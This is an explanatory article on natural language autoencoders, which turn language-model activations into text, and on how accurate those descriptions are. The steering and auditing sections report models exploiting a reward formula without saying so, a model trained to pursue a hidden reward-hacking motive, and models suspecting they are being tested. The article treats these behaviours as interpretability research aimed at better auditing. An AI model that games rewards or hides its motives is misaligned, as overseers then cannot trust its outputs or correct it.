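An activation oracle needs a question, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings shifted the scores by up to 10%. The oracles also gave confident false answers. For example, when asked about a response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one gave a made-up reason about memorable brand names.

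Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which these Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026, need neither questions nor correct answers. An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the language model under study. The describer receives one activation vector h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs an estimate ĥ. Training tries to minimise

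L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ],

where every h has been rescaled to length 1. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ],

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.8 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0.

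An untrained describer produces nonsense because it has never seen an activation in place of a word. So another model, Claude Opus 4.5, first reads the text before each activation and guesses which features of it a language model would use to predict the next words. The describer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This training alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

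Reinforcement learning then improves both parts. The describer generates several descriptions of the same activation, and those with lower reconstruction error get a higher reward. If two descriptions lead to errors of 0.2 and 0.4, training makes descriptions like the first more probable. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions to predict the activations better. A penalty keeps the describer's language from changing too much during training. For three Claude models, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) reached 0.6 to 0.8.

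This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so training could produce a private code between the two parts. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and measured the FVE again. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, though the descriptions may still be false.

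### Steering by editing a description

The reconstructor makes it possible to test a description by changing it. Given the first line of a couplet about a man who had to grab a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 ended the second line with "rabbit". Descriptions of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced every "rabbit" in such a description with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two outputs, Δ, to change the model's activation:

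h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

When the steering strength α was high enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were clumsy. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the edit could have made that word more likely without changing any plan.

A second experiment is harder to explain that way. A user asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one activation and steered with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than when steered in a random direction, even though the edit didn't add the word "odd". This is good evidence that the edited part of the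 description corresponds to something the model uses. But the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface. Successful steering also doesn't show that the rest of the description is true.

### How many of the claims are true?

Some claims in a description are about the text the model was reading, so readers can check them. For the couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about the general theme, but only 28% of claims about named people, places or things and 24% of claims about finer details.

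The false claims were usually related to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, a description named a specific chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention. This makes the false claims more convincing to a reader who knows the subject.

Claims that recur at several nearby positions in the text are more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description also tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for confirmation by other methods.

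These figures don't directly measure the accuracy of the claims that matter most to an auditor, such as the claim that a model suspects it is being tested. If a quarter of the claims about details of the text are right, one shouldn't assume that claims about hidden reasoning are right more often. They could be right less often, because there is no text to check them against.

### Good reconstructions from false statements

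Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether the text describes it correctly. Suppose a describer for the imaginary classifier always wrote "umbrella" when the layer registered a wheel. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, so it would learn to turn "umbrella" into the activations for a wheel. The reconstruction could be perfect even though every such description was false. Paraphrasing "umbrella" as "parasol" might not expose the problem either, because the reconstructor could produce similar activations from related words.

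Researchers who replicated the method in August 2026 found that something close to this can happen. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one, Claude made honest guesses about each text, as in the original method. For the other, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text. For example, when a text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude traced the craft to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

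| Starting statements | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE at the end | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if another Claude model judged it true of the text. The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, though 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. A researcher could not have told from the FVE alone which describer had started from falsehoods. Reinforcement learning also made the first NLA's describer less accurate.

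Training does remove some unwanted statements. In another run, every starting description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and the demand disappeared from all descriptions within 100 iterations. A sentence that is always the same takes up space in a length-limited text without helping to tell activations apart. The same pressure doesn't remove false statements that vary with the input, because they can help to tell activations apart.

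Even when Claude wrote false statements, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word strongly affects the activation. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph, which is about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. So a few correct fragments might account for most of the reconstruction, and the false claims might add little. Alternatively, the false statements may differ from text to text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to decode.

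The replication used only one model, with 7 billion weights, and a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic had used for the same model. Even its honest describer was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, which produced more true claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61. Larger models may well confabulate less, but the experiment shows that a high FVE does not always mean the description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes the safer approach of judging each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. It still leaves open whether such a claim describes what the model computes next.

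### Evidence that the descriptions are useful

NLAs are most convincing when a description leads to a discovery that researchers can check without it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The descriptions were useful here even if many of their details were wrong.

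Confirming that a model suspects a test is harder when the model doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of suspicion in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The 26% depends partly on their decision to count a problem if any of 50 sampled descriptions showed suspicion.

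They also tested whether NLAs help to find a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in the models that score answers during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor had to discover the common motive behind the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

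That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. When it could search only the documents from the first stage of training that had taught the model about the flaws, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions from a later layer didn't mention the motive. The describer had also started as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained some knowledge of the flaws. That may not matter to an auditor looking for clues, but a clue supports a claim about the activation only if it came from the activation.

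Models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it offer a cleaner test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied describers trained on four original models to twelve copies that had been trained this way, and the descriptions named the secret word at 14–27% of positions. The word doesn't appear in the nearby text, so a describer can't simply copy it, although it could still guess the word from the hints. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, described the difference between the activations of a copy with a secret word and those of the original model. They recovered the word for most of the copies, and further training on such differences improved the results for copies not used in that training.

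### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether better reconstructions make descriptions more useful for audits. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and asked, for example, when the author of a book passage had lived or what an essay writer's native language was. Qwen usually answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text, so the descriptions brought out information that the model had but did not use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so descriptions have less to add when the model is more capable.

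All their scores improved during the first 100 training iterations. After that, some kept rising, but the scores for historical periods and for naming a plausible method behind a maths answer fell, even as the reconstructions improved. Because the describer has limited space, details that help to rebuild the activation can displace details that an auditor needs. In another test, the task was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor improvements to the method helped. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

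Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce confabulation by rewarding claims that a judge could verify and penalising those it could refute. Doing this throughout training produced descriptions with fewer false claims, but they were vague. A describer can always improve its accuracy by leaving things out if omissions aren't penalised. For example, one text announced a Korean-language event where the winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary describer placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is true but uninformative.

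Adding the reward only for the last 50 iterations gave better results. The share of true claims rose substantially, and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. The describer kept most of its other abilities but became less likely to detect a concept that the researchers had added to the activations. The judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so the reward did not directly improve claims about the model's reasoning.

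The amount of computation required is another obstacle. An NLA writes around 500 words or word-pieces for each activation it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in a text longer than about ten thousand words or word-pieces. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over longer stretches of text, which made it easier to detect that a model had fabricated a result, because the signs of fabrication extended over many positions. It also made it harder to detect a secret word, which showed up mainly at one position.

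Anthropic uses such tools despite these problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the company's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand networks completely to safety work with nearer-term benefits. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less and less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.
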